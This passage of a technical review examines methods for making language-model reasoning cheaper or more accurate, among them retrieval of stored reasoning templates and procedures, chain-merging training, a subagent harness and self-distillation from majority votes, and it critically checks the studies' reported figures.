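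The experiments above mostly leave δ unknown. The main results for MathFusion, h1 and R-HORIZON compare one chain before training with one chain after it, not one trained chain with a vote or merge over many untrained ones. The closest comparison is in h1. On questions that link six to eight problems, a perfect selector over 128 chains from the untrained model did worse than the same selector over chains from the trained model, but that doesn't show how a single trained chain would do. An operator would have to run the missing comparison on its own questions. It could also sample several chains from the trained model, in which case the training would improve accuracy rather than save compute.

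Training costs vary widely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one to four graphics processors. Each fine-tuning run took one to two hours, and each reinforcement-learning run took two to three. One run of each takes at most 20 processor-hours, or $40 at an illustrative $2 per hour. At a saving of $0.15 per question, training would pay for itself in under 300 questions, but the model was small and the task artificial. A larger model needs more and costlier hardware, and the total cost also includes failed runs, generated data and testing.

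A service also has to reach the break-even point of 33,000 questions before its model is out of date. At 1,000 questions a day, that takes about a month. At 20 a day, it takes more than four years, and by then the operator will probably have replaced the model and would have to repeat the training.

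## Reusing reasoning from solved questions at inference time

Retrieval methods split earlier solutions into reusable pieces, store them, and give the model the most relevant ones when a new question arrives, without changing the model's parameters. Because the stored solutions are text, a newer model can also use them after the original is replaced, unlike a skill learned through training.

Buffer of Thoughts, a 2024 method, distilled general templates from solved problems and retrieved one to guide the model on each new problem. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such a template is fixed before the question arrives, so it helps only when the new problem closely resembles an old one. They tested the method with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on four sets of math contest problems. It averaged 46.7%, compared with 65.7% for one ordinary chain, and used almost five times as many tokens. But the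 earlier template methods mainly targeted models without long reasoning, so Buffer of Thoughts was not built for this setting.

### Retrieval-of-Thought: a walk through stored steps

Ahmed and colleagues' own system, Retrieval-of-Thought, arranges its template library as a graph in which each node is one step, such as taking logarithms of both sides of an equation. Some links connect a step to the next one in the same template. Others connect steps with similar meanings, usually from different templates. Two steps get a similarity link if their embeddings score at least 0.85 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A step has three or four similarity links on average.

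When a question arrives, the system keeps only steps from templates of the right type, such as algebra or geometry. (The researchers labeled the test problems by hand, which a real service would have to automate.) It starts from the step with the highest value of

0.8 × q + 0.2 × f

where q is the similarity between the step and the question, and f is 1 if the step comes first in its template and 0 otherwise. It then moves repeatedly to the neighbor with the highest value of

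q + s

where s is 1 if the neighbor is the next step of the same template and 0 otherwise. The walk ends after eight steps, or earlier if no neighbor scores well enough. The steps along the way form the new template.

This rule allows less recombination than the graph seems to allow. Since q is at most 1, a similar step from another template is almost never chosen over the next step of the current one. The walk therefore almost always follows one template to its end before it jumps to another.

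In one of the paper's examples, the template's only step is to take logarithms to bring down the exponents. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, gives log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10 and asks for xy. The step turns these equations into x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10. The two logarithms are reciprocals, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100 and xy = 25. With the template at the start of its reasoning, the model used 920 tokens, compared with 6,022 without it.

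### Shorter chains, often at a cost in accuracy

The template can go in the prompt or at the start of the model's own reasoning. The table averages results over three years of the AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest. The last two columns compare a chain that starts with the template to an ordinary chain.

| Qwen3 model | Ordinary chain | Template in prompt | Template in reasoning | Change in tokens | Change in latency |
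|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.6% | 15.7% | 5.4% | −63% | −79% |
| 1.7B | 45.2% | 41.6% | 31.9% | −25% | −36% |
| 4B | 65.6% | 65.2% | 66.6% | −12% | −15% |
| 8B | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.5% | −11% | −12% |
| 14B | 77.2% | 74.0% | 68.9% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the template to the prompt increased every model's token use by 2 to 8%. The template shortened the reasoning chains of the four smaller models, but only the 4B model kept its accuracy. The paper's headline figure, an 82% cut in latency, comes from the 0.6B model, which lost two thirds of its correct answers. The text also reports higher averages than the full results support. For example, it gives 83% for the 8B model, whose four scores average 62.5%.

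The tests contained only 15 to 40 problems each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Voting had a much larger effect, raising the 4B model's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.1% while using 3.7 times as many tokens.

The size of the library also mattered. The 8B model scored 17 points higher with the full graph than with 900 randomly chosen templates. Searching the graph took about 0.04 seconds per question.

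Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, saved more tokens with a much larger library. A strong model condensed attempts at 93,000 math problems into short cards describing when a method applies, what to do and what to avoid. Cards from failed attempts include the correction. For each of 10,000 new problems, the system retrieved one card by matching keywords. With these cards, Doubao Seed 1.8 used 59% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed (95.1% to 94.9%). GPT-OSS-120B used 22% fewer tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 93.7%.

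The library and the test problems came from the same collection, which favors the method. With cards from a separate set of 7,616 contest problems, average accuracy on 120 contest questions changed by −1.1 to +1.9 points, depending on the model. Four of the five models generated 5 to 18% fewer tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash generated 9% more.

*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by distilling skills from reasoning in advance and giving them to the model with reasoning turned off. In its tests on four agent benchmarks, turning on GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mode multiplied output tokens by 3.0 to 5.1. The distilled skills gave a better tradeoff between success rate and tokens on all four benchmarks than turning reasoning on or off.

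### Reasoning Memory: 32 million small procedures

Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, used retrieval to raise accuracy rather than to shorten chains. Their system, Reasoning Memory, stores about 32 million pairs, each a sub-question and a short procedure for answering it. To build the pairs, the researchers took one reasoning chain for each of about 3.2 million questions from a public collection. The model QwQ-32B split each chain into about ten sub-questions and wrote a procedure of about 200 tokens for each, leaving out the original calculations.

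One AIME 2025 problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The system starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about looking for a similar basic problem, then uses the model's next sentence as the search query instead of the text of the problem. Here, the model asked what 17 in base b equals in decimal. The search returned a procedure for converting a number from any base, and the system inserted it into the reasoning as a hint.

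The model then continued from the hint, writing 17 as b + 7 and 97 as 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. The only possible bases above 9 are 21 and 49, so the answer is their sum, 70.

### Sharing samples among procedures

The system retrieves several procedures but shows each chain only one. With a budget of m samples and k procedures, it writes m/k chains for each procedure, rounded down. It then filters the chains by length, since a model's shorter chains for a question tend to be right more often. A chain of length r gets the score

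(longest − r) / (longest − shortest)

so the shortest chain scores 1 and the longest scores 0. The system drops any procedure whose chains average 0.1 or less, and keeps the n shortest of the remaining chains.

Suppose three procedures each get two chains, with these lengths in tokens.

| Procedure | Chain lengths | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 and 6,000 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 5,000 and 9,000 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 |
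| C | 13,500 and 14,000 | 0.05 and 0 | 0.025 |

The system drops C, probably because the hint didn't suit the problem, and keeps the four chains from A and B. This can go wrong when a misleading hint makes the model settle quickly on a wrong answer.

Trying many procedures worked better than sampling heavily from a few. An 8-billion-parameter model generated 20 to 100 samples per question, either spread over 20 procedures or with 20 samples for each of the best few. When the samples were spread over 20 procedures, accuracy on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench's programming problems kept rising up to 100 samples, while extra samples helped less on GPQA Diamond.

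### The compute-matched comparison

To separate the effect of retrieval from that of extra sampling, Wu and colleagues also ran each model without retrieval, using the same number of samples and preference for short chains. Both versions kept four chains from a budget of eight, or eight from a budget of 30. The score is the average accuracy of the kept chains, not the result of a vote.

At 30 samples, average accuracy was 59.8% with retrieval, 54.9% for the matched baseline and 50.0% with no retrieval. The reported gains of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over the matched baseline are relative. Half of the 9.8-point total gain came from sampling more chains and keeping the short ones, and retrieval added the other 4.9 points. These accuracies are averages over three models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

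| Benchmark | No retrieval | 30 samples, no retrieval | 30 samples, with retrieval | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.3% | 66.9% | 72.4% | 5.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 44.3% | 50.2% | 60.8% | 10.7 |
| MATH-500 | 85.1% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 30.8% | 34.4% | 38.7% | 4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 31.4% | 37.4% | 41.5% | 4.1 |

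More than a third of the average gain from retrieval comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The gain also varied by model: 7.4 points for OpenThinker3-7B, 4.5 for Qwen3-32B and 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Still, retrieval beat the matched baseline in 34 of 36 comparisons across both budgets, and both exceptions were Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond.

With a budget of eight samples, retrieval raised the average from 53.3% to 58.0%. The system split that budget among three procedures, which under its own rule yields only six chains, so the baseline had slightly more compute.

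The researchers also compared retrieval with a majority vote over 30 samples, using the two smaller models on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Retrieval won three of the four comparisons by 0.9 to 18.5 points. The exception was the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, which scored 47.2% with the vote and 46.1% with retrieval.

### Which parts of the design matter

The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, used the 8B model on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and the older LiveCodeBench problems. Across these three tests, the matched baseline averaged 42.6% and the full system 44.9%. Storing one procedure for each whole problem instead of one for each sub-question lowered the average to 43.1%, removing most of the gain. Searching with the original question instead of the model's own query lowered it to 43.8%. These differences are small and come from one model, but they all favor the full system.

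In another control, the model wrote its query but received an empty hint. OpenThinker3-7B scored 54.7% on AIME 2024 in this setting, compared with 64.7% for the matched baseline and 75.8% with a real hint, so the benefit does not come from the pause to write a query.

The mix of subjects in the store had less predictable effects. About 3 million of the 3.2 million source questions are about science, but retrieval helped least on GPQA Diamond, the science test. A store built only from programming solutions worked better than one built only from mathematics, even on AIME 2024, a mathematics test. The researchers suggest that the model learns general habits from programming solutions, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking the result.

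Retrieval added almost nothing for a model that had probably trained on the same material. According to its documentation, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B was trained on versions of the collection used to build the retrieval store. With retrieval, it scored 1.6 points above the matched baseline on AIME 2024, 1.4 below on GPQA Diamond and 0.1 below on LiveCodeBench. The exact training data is unknown, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that retrieval and training on the same solutions partly replace each other.

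A library can also guide training. *TemplateRL* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extracted sequences of reasoning moves from 500 solved problems and used them to steer a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.8% on five math tests, compared with 43.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike retrieval, this method changes the model's parameters.

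### The cost of building and searching the store

Writing 32 million procedures of about 208 tokens each takes at least 6.7 billion output tokens, or $6,700 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. The actual cost would be higher because QwQ-32B also generates its own reasoning and reads the source chain for every procedure. A cheaper model can write the procedures about as well, since a store written by Qwen3-8B averaged 44.8% in the ablation tests, compared with 44.9% for the original.

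Searching the store is fast compared with writing a chain. On one graphics processor with Qwen3-8B, the query and the search each took less than a second. A single long chain took about ten seconds, and a full run with 30 samples took about a minute.

### Retrieved material that lowers accuracy

Most kinds of retrieved text made these reasoning models worse. The table shows the average over the same three models and six benchmarks, without filtering by length.

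| What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% |
| Google search results | 51.1% |
| Documents from a large web collection | 43.7% |
| Openings of three similar reasoning chains | 44.4% |
| Summary of one similar reasoning chain | 45.1% |
| Template from a library of 420 | 46.3% |
| Template from a library of 39 | 46.8% |

The reasoning chains came from the same collection as Reasoning Memory's procedures, so the source can't explain the difference. Documents from the web collection had modestly helped models without long reasoning, but reasoning models from the same families often gained little or got worse.

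Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a short note for each problem without revealing the answer. Some notes contained relevant facts, and others described a procedure. Facts raised the average accuracy of three reasoning models by 1.9 to 8.9 points, and procedures raised it by 2.8 to 10.6. Reasoning models can therefore use outside help if it fits the problem. But GPT-5.2 wrote each note for a specific problem, so a search would rarely find anything as relevant.

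Even complete worked solutions can lower a model's accuracy. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a worked example in the prompt greatly improved a model's arithmetic. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, ran a similar test on five reasoning models. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a set of 114,000 and put their full solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, in the prompt. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 points. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

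The first of the two causes the paper gives is that a model treats a similar-looking question as the same question and copies steps from the example. The paper's illustration of this is weak. The model concluded that the two sets of alternate digits in a number made from the digits 1 to 8 must each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied step, but the conclusion is correct because the number had to be divisible by 22.

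The second cause is that a model fails to adapt a useful method. One solved example listed the forbidden pairs of neighbors. The new problem had 16 chairs and forbade three occupied chairs in a row, so the model should have listed triples. Instead, it assumed that no two neighboring chairs could be occupied.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues found a smaller loss in a controlled test on 500 math questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.6% with no help, 87.2% with solved examples and 89.8% with raw reasoning chains. Their structured cards lowered its score to 85.2% when the library held only 2,500 cards, but it scored 90.8% with 60,000 cards, about the same as with no help, and 91.2% with the full 93,000. In a trial on 100 problems, *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) found that the best number of examples depended on the model and task, and that some combinations used more tokens or lost a little accuracy.

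### Turning an example into advice

Wang, Liang and colleagues propose a remedy called Insight-to-Solve. The model first compares the example's question with the new one and lists the differences. It then reads the example's solution and notes which methods should carry over. Finally, it solves the new question using only these notes, not the example itself. An extended version also has the model criticize and revise its solution several times.

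The table compares this with voting on AIME 2025. The three-way vote uses as many calls containing the question as the basic method, and the 32-way vote uses roughly as many as the extended method.

| Model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 3 | Extended version | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
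| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

The basic method beat the vote of three by less than one problem out of 30, and the vote of 32 beat the extended version by similar margins. On GPQA Diamond, the basic method was ahead by at most 0.2 points, while the extended version beat the vote of 32 for two of the three models. The remedy therefore removes the harm, but its gain is about the same as that from voting with the same number of calls. The comparison also leaves out the tokens used to read the example.

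Reasoning Memory avoids some of the copying because its hints contain no full solution, but the hints can still be unsuited to the question. For one AIME problem about the zeros of sin(7π·sin(5x)), the model's query repeated the specific function, and the search returned procedures for unrelated trigonometric equations. On a GPQA question about two stars, the hint explained how brightness usually changes with a star's size, which did not apply to the stars in the question. Some successes are also weak evidence that retrieval helps. In one of the paper's successful examples, a problem about two thirds of a school's students, the hint explained how to divide 3.6 by 1.6, and the model solved the problem by ordinary algebra.

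### ThinkRetrieve: a new example at each step

Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, returned to complete worked examples but inserted them during reasoning. Each time the model finishes a stretch of reasoning, the system prompts it for a provisional answer, then searches 309,609 solved problems using the question and that answer. The system inserts the closest match and instructs the model to check its work against that example. This repeats until the token budget, which includes the inserted examples, runs out.

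The table averages the results over five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 90.7% | 37.5% |
| Longer reasoning, prompted to continue | 91.4% | 42.0% |
| Three similar examples before reasoning | 90.3% | 37.8% |
| Random examples during reasoning | 91.0% | 42.9% |
| Similar examples during reasoning (ThinkRetrieve) | 92.6% | 47.6% |

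Giving examples at the start hardly changed accuracy, while giving similar examples during reasoning added 5.6 points on AIME 2025 over reasoning for longer. Random examples did about as well as longer reasoning, so the gain comes from the content of the examples. The method ran about 6% slower than longer reasoning in one test. The scores use the token budget that worked best on the test questions for each method and model, so accuracy in practice is likely to be somewhat lower.

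Singh and colleagues also compared ThinkRetrieve with voting on hard MATH-500 problems, using Qwen3-1.7B and a total of about 8,000 tokens for each method. ThinkRetrieve scored 47%, while votes over two, four and eight chains scored 30%, 25% and 20%. The token limit puts voting at a disadvantage, because splitting 8,000 tokens among eight chains leaves 1,000 for each, too few for the model to finish a hard problem. A vote over full-length chains would use more tokens but be a better test.

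An example that resembles the problem but differs in one important respect can make the model confidently wrong. It then repeats the same error across samples, so a vote over them would not correct it. The method also needs a large collection of solved problems in the right subject, and Singh and colleagues have not tested it on subjects where one is hard to build, such as programming.

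## Methods that use both kinds of combination

Reasoning Memory mixes the two kinds at inference by taking hints from other questions and giving them to many chains for one question. Other methods mix them in training. Some merge several chains for the same question into one training example. One recent method uses composed problems, like those of MathFusion and h1, to teach a model to divide up work and merge the results.

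### Several chains in one output

In *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*, Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) trained models to write several chains one after another and then a single final answer. They call this Diverse Chain of Thought (DCoT).

To build the training data for DCoT, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to four chains for each question and kept the ones that reached the right answer. Each training example contains the question, a number k, then k chains and the answer. A control model was trained on the same chains, with each one as a separate example. The user chooses k when running the trained DCoT model. Every chain in the data is correct, so the data contains no examples of a mistake being repaired. In early trials, adding wrong chains made the results worse.

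The researchers tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on eight question sets. On the development questions, the control averaged 58.9 over the four models. The DCoT models scored 59.7 with one chain, 60.9 with two, and no higher with three or four. These gains are small, since the standard deviation between training runs for the same model and number of chains was as high as 2.8 points.

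The team also read 31 questions that a 7-billion-parameter model got wrong with one chain and right with two. In 21 of them the first chain was the same in both runs, and in 15 of those 21 the second chain used different reasoning. All 31 were chosen because two chains succeeded where one failed, so they don't show how often a second chain helps. On multiple-choice questions with three chains, the third chain corrected a wrong answer from the second 45 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one 27 times.

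The chains in this study averaged only about 130 tokens. The model writes them in sequence, so a second chain roughly doubles the wait. That hardly matters at 130 tokens, but it would for the 10,000-token chains that newer models write.

### How CoT-Evo crosses two chains

Feng and colleagues instead merge the chains before training, so the small model they train writes only one chain. Their method, CoT-Evo, borrows from genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidates by combining and altering the better ones.

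The population for each question starts with six chains. The writers are three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3) and a fourth model with three different prompts. Some writers also receive background facts, which GPT-5-mini produced by working backward from the known answer. A program then scores each chain:

score = correct + 0.3 × length + 0.1 × knowledge

Here "correct" is 1 for a right chain and 0 for a wrong one. "Length" is 1 for a normal length, 0.5 for a very long chain and 0 for a very short one. "Knowledge" is a rating from 1 to 5 by a model that compares the chain with the background facts. A right chain always ranks above a wrong one, because it scores at least 1.1 and a wrong one scores at most 0.8.

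In each round the program picks three parents. It favors chains that differ from the others and that outscore their nearest neighbors, so that one style of reasoning doesn't take over the population. If a parent's answer is wrong, the program may cross it with another chain, in three steps:

1. A model reads the failed chain together with the correct answer and finds the first sentence after which the reasoning goes wrong and never recovers. The program cuts the chain there. Errors that the chain later corrects stay in.
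2. The model compares the failed chain with the other one and lists the facts that only the other chain has. It uses the correct answer to discard the false ones.
3. The model that wrote the failed chain continues from the cut. It receives the list in the middle of its own reasoning, with an instruction to check each fact again before using it.

The program can mutate a chain instead of performing a crossover. It adds detail, removes redundant steps, or has a model diagnose the errors and try again with advice on avoiding them. It keeps the six best chains in each round. After up to five rounds, the best-scoring chain becomes the training example.

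One of the paper's cases is a question about the order of six steps in an experiment on an artificial cell membrane. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B both put preparing the agar bridges, which are part of the electrical circuit, before forming the membrane. The evolved chain had the correct order, with the membrane formed first. The reason given was that the bridges could damage the membrane, which is doubtful because the step is to prepare the bridges, not to put them in place. A model that can see the answer can invent an argument that leads to it, and the student then learns that argument.

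### What the crossed chains add

The researchers compared CoT-Evo with three methods that select chains without rewriting them. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on questions about biology protocols. The second column gives the share of training questions for which each method produced a usable chain.

| Training data | Usable questions | Questions about protocols | Ordering steps | Finding errors |
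|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% | 37.1% | 59.0% |
| Correct chains from the best single teacher | 37.5% | 60.1% | 36.8% | 61.6% |
| Best correct chain from any teacher | 53.6% | 60.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |
| Best of 21 chains from one teacher | 49.8% | 60.3% | 36.9% | 60.8% |
| CoT-Evo | 72.9% | 64.9% | 54.4% | 64.5% |

The largest gain was on ordering steps, 11 points over the best selection method. On chemistry tasks, the same student did better on most measures but slightly worse on editing molecules and predicting reactions.

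The best-of-21 row matches the largest number of chains that CoT-Evo can write for a question, so the gain doesn't come from sampling alone. Two other differences remain. CoT-Evo supplied usable chains for about 14,600 of the 20,000 protocol questions, compared with about 10,700 for the best selection method. Its student therefore had more to learn from, including harder questions. CoT-Evo also used the correct answer to write chains, while the other methods used it only to filter them.

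In an ablation, removing crossover, which combines two chains, lowered the three students' average accuracy on the protocol tasks by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Removing mutation, which corrects one chain at a time, lowered it by 3.1 to 4.4 points.

### Hermes: composed problems that teach delegation

AggLM learns to merge chains by training on ordinary math problems. *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) adds composed problems to the training, each designed so that one particular way of using several chains should help.

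Hermes is a harness, a program that runs a model repeatedly and controls what text each run receives. Each run is limited to about 8,000 tokens. The main run can give up to three tasks to subagents, which are fresh runs of the same model that receive only the task. Each subagent returns a report of a few sentences. The main run can then assign up to three more tasks before it must answer. A full attempt can use seven runs, or about 56,000 tokens.

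The model chooses what its subagents do. They can solve the whole problem by the same method or different ones, solve separate parts, check an answer or single steps, or settle a disagreement. Without training, this freedom lowered accuracy. Qwen3-4B solved 37.1% of 238 contest problems alone but 16.2% with subagents.

Ordinary contest problems rarely call for all these strategies, so the researchers built new ones from 903 existing problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote each new problem to hide where the original problems had been joined, and the researchers dropped any that became much harder to solve. They added 500 of the remaining problems to 5,239 ordinary ones.

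| Type | Number | Construction | Intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 214 | Add the answers to two or three unrelated problems | Hand out the parts, then combine the results |
| Chaining | 86 | The first answer decides which of three problems comes next | Wait for one result before giving out the next task |
| Verifying | 100 | Add the true answer to a value that someone claims to have found | Check a result before relying on it |
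| Multi-attempt | 50 | Reword a problem of medium difficulty | Compare several attempts |
| Single-attempt | 50 | Reword an easy problem | Recognize that one attempt is enough |

The answers to the first three types are remainders after division by 1,000. In one chaining problem, the first part asks how many four-digit numbers have digits that add up to 12, which is 342. The rule 1 + (342 mod 3) then selects the first of three further questions, whose answer is 7, for a total of 349. If the first answer had been 343, the rule would have selected the second question. Subagents that start on all the parts at once therefore begin before it is determined which further question counts. Starting together has no such disadvantage in a splitting problem.

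Each verifying problem has two versions, one with a correct claim and one with a false claim. One false claim is that the corners of a 24-sided figure can be paired up with segments of equal length in 4,208 ways, when the true number is 113. A model that always trusts the claim gets only the versions with correct claims right. However, a model can get full marks by ignoring the claim and solving the problem itself, so these problems reward a right result more than checking.

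The single-attempt problems probably do even less to discourage unnecessary subagents. The reward depends only on the final answer, so extra subagents aren't penalized. Training also skips any group of attempts that are all correct, which will often happen on easy problems.

The model first imitated 5,466 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then trained with reinforcement learning on the mixed set. Early in reinforcement learning, the harness limited each round to either solving or checking. Later it mostly let the model choose.

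### Whether the trained model gains more from extra compute

The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-4B. The composed test problems come from contest questions and follow the same recipes as the training problems. FrontierScience is a set of science questions.

| Model and set-up | Contests | Composed problems | BeyondAIME | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one run of 8,000 tokens | 37.1% | 50.7% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
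| Untrained, one run of 56,000 tokens | 41.8% | 59.7% | 31.1% | 24.6% |
| Untrained, with subagents | 16.2% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| After imitation, with subagents | 39.9% | 57.2% | 31.0% | 18.9% |
| After both stages, one run of 8,000 tokens | 36.4% | 55.2% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| After both stages, with subagents | 47.3% | 74.0% | 38.5% | 24.1% |

Before training, using subagents lowered the model's score on the contests by 21 points. After training, it raised the score by 11, while the model's accuracy in a single run hardly changed. The training therefore taught the model to use extra runs without making it better at mathematics. On the science questions, using subagents only brought the trained model back to about where the untrained model had started.

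The gains also extended to budgets larger than the one used in training. When subagents could launch their own subagents, which allows up to 43 runs instead of seven, contest accuracy rose from 47.3% to 55.6%. The accuracy of the model trained only by imitation rose by less than a point. Letting the main run summarize its progress and start again, up to three times in all, gave 53.0%.

In one attempt, the trained model was asked how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. Three subagents answered 69, 71 and 69, so a vote would have returned 69. Their reports disagreed about how many primes to exclude, so the model assigned two checks and one new attempt. All three returned 70, the right answer. One of the first three subagents had listed the correct counts, 98 − 24 − 4, but subtracted wrongly.

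Li and colleagues don't compare the trained model with a vote over seven separate runs, which would show how much the delegation itself helps. They do make a similar comparison with Recursive Self-Aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges its own candidate solutions. This method brought the untrained model to 46.0% on the contests, only 1.3 points below the trained model with subagents, though the two procedures may use different amounts of compute.

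Adding the composed problems had no clear effect on contest accuracy. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 47.3% with the gradual schedule, and lowered it from 46.1% to 45.3% when the two kinds of harness were mixed from the start. Standard deviations across three training runs were between 0.8 and 1.9 points, so both changes could be chance. Adding 500 reworded ordinary problems gave 45.6%, which suggests that extra volume wasn't what helped. The ablation covers only the contests, so it doesn't show how much the composed problems contributed to the 19-point gain on composed problems.

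### Training a model on its own vote

A vote can also serve as the training signal. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) introduces CANON, which samples 32 chains for a question with no known answer, takes the majority answer, and picks the most probable chain that reaches it. A frozen copy of the model reads that chain as a reference and computes next-token probabilities at every position in all 32 chains. The model trains to match these probabilities without seeing the reference.

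CANON trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 83 problems from the 2023 AMC contest and raised its single-chain accuracy on those problems from 66.0% to 76.5% in about 1.2 hours on a GPU. Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the majority reached 70 to 71% in six to ten hours. CANON also improved results on tests the model had not trained on, by 7.0 points on AIME 2024, 2.5 on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on GPQA Diamond. Training on questions where the majority had been confidently wrong made the model worse, so CANON has the main weakness of majority voting as well as its benefit.

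### Do the gains add up?

If training raises the accuracy of one chain by 10 points and merging several chains adds 8, doing both would ideally add 18 points. Testing this requires results for the same model with one output and with several combined, each before and after training. Few papers report all four results. The table includes the cases from this section and one from Aggarwal and colleagues' study of trained mergers. In the DCoT rows, "before" means the control trained on separate chains.

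| Model and training | Combined by | One output, before | Combined, before | One output, after | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 (1.3B), DCoT | Vote of 4 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Phi 2 (2.7B), DCoT | Vote of 4 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, DCoT | Vote of 4 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, DCoT | Vote of 4 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| 4B model, solver training (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Prompted merge | 44.7 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 |
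| Qwen3-4B, Hermes training | Recursive Self-Aggregation | 37.1 | 46.0 | 36.4 | 50.5 |

For the four DCoT models, the separate gains from training and voting add up to 3.5 points on average, while using both gave a gain of 3.0. Results varied a lot between models. For Llama 2 7B, voting added almost nothing after training, mainly because its score on one set of logic puzzles fell from 41.9 to 28.2. On GSM8K alone, the separate gains add up to 8.9 points, and using both gave 9.0.

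Solver training already provided part of the benefit of merging, which shrank from 6.7 points to 4.6. Hermes training left single runs no better but increased the benefit of aggregation from 8.9 points to 14.1.

Two other studies report only part of the comparison. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a 64-chain vote on MATH scored 44.0% with the original PaLM 2-L and 48.8% after the model trained on its own filtered solutions. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that sampling several answers still helped after training on the majority answers from debates between copies of a model.

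Training sometimes leaves almost no room for a vote to improve accuracy. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. On GSM8K, the original model was right 56% of the time per attempt, and a version trained on 2.3 million reasoning chains and then refined further was right 93% of the time. With 16 attempts, every version got at least one right answer on 94 to 97% of the questions. A vote could therefore add at most 4 points to the trained version's accuracy and about 40 to the original's. On this test, the training mostly made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach.

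The trained version's final answers also became much more alike, and turning off its reasoning did not restore the variety. Less variety doesn't necessarily hurt a vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that voting benefits when a model concentrates on the right answer, while best-of-N selection benefits from variety.

The choice of training chains also affects whether voting helps. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), voting over 30 chains improved a small model trained on a larger model's chains only if the training data had several chains per question, with the wrong ones left in. DCoT's results with wrong chains were the opposite, but DCoT was evaluated on the accuracy of a single output.

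A developer who plans to sample N chains can also build that into the training. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) multiplies each question's influence on training by a factor that depends on p, the chance that one chain is right. When one success in N is enough, the factor is

Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With a single chain, this factor is always 1. With eight, it is 0.67 for a question the model solves 10% of the time and 0.03 for one it solves half the time, since eight attempts at the second question will almost certainly include a right one. Training therefore focuses mostly on questions that sampling doesn't already solve reliably. The paper derives a similar factor for voting, treating a vote as correct when a fixed number of the N chains are right, which is an approximation.
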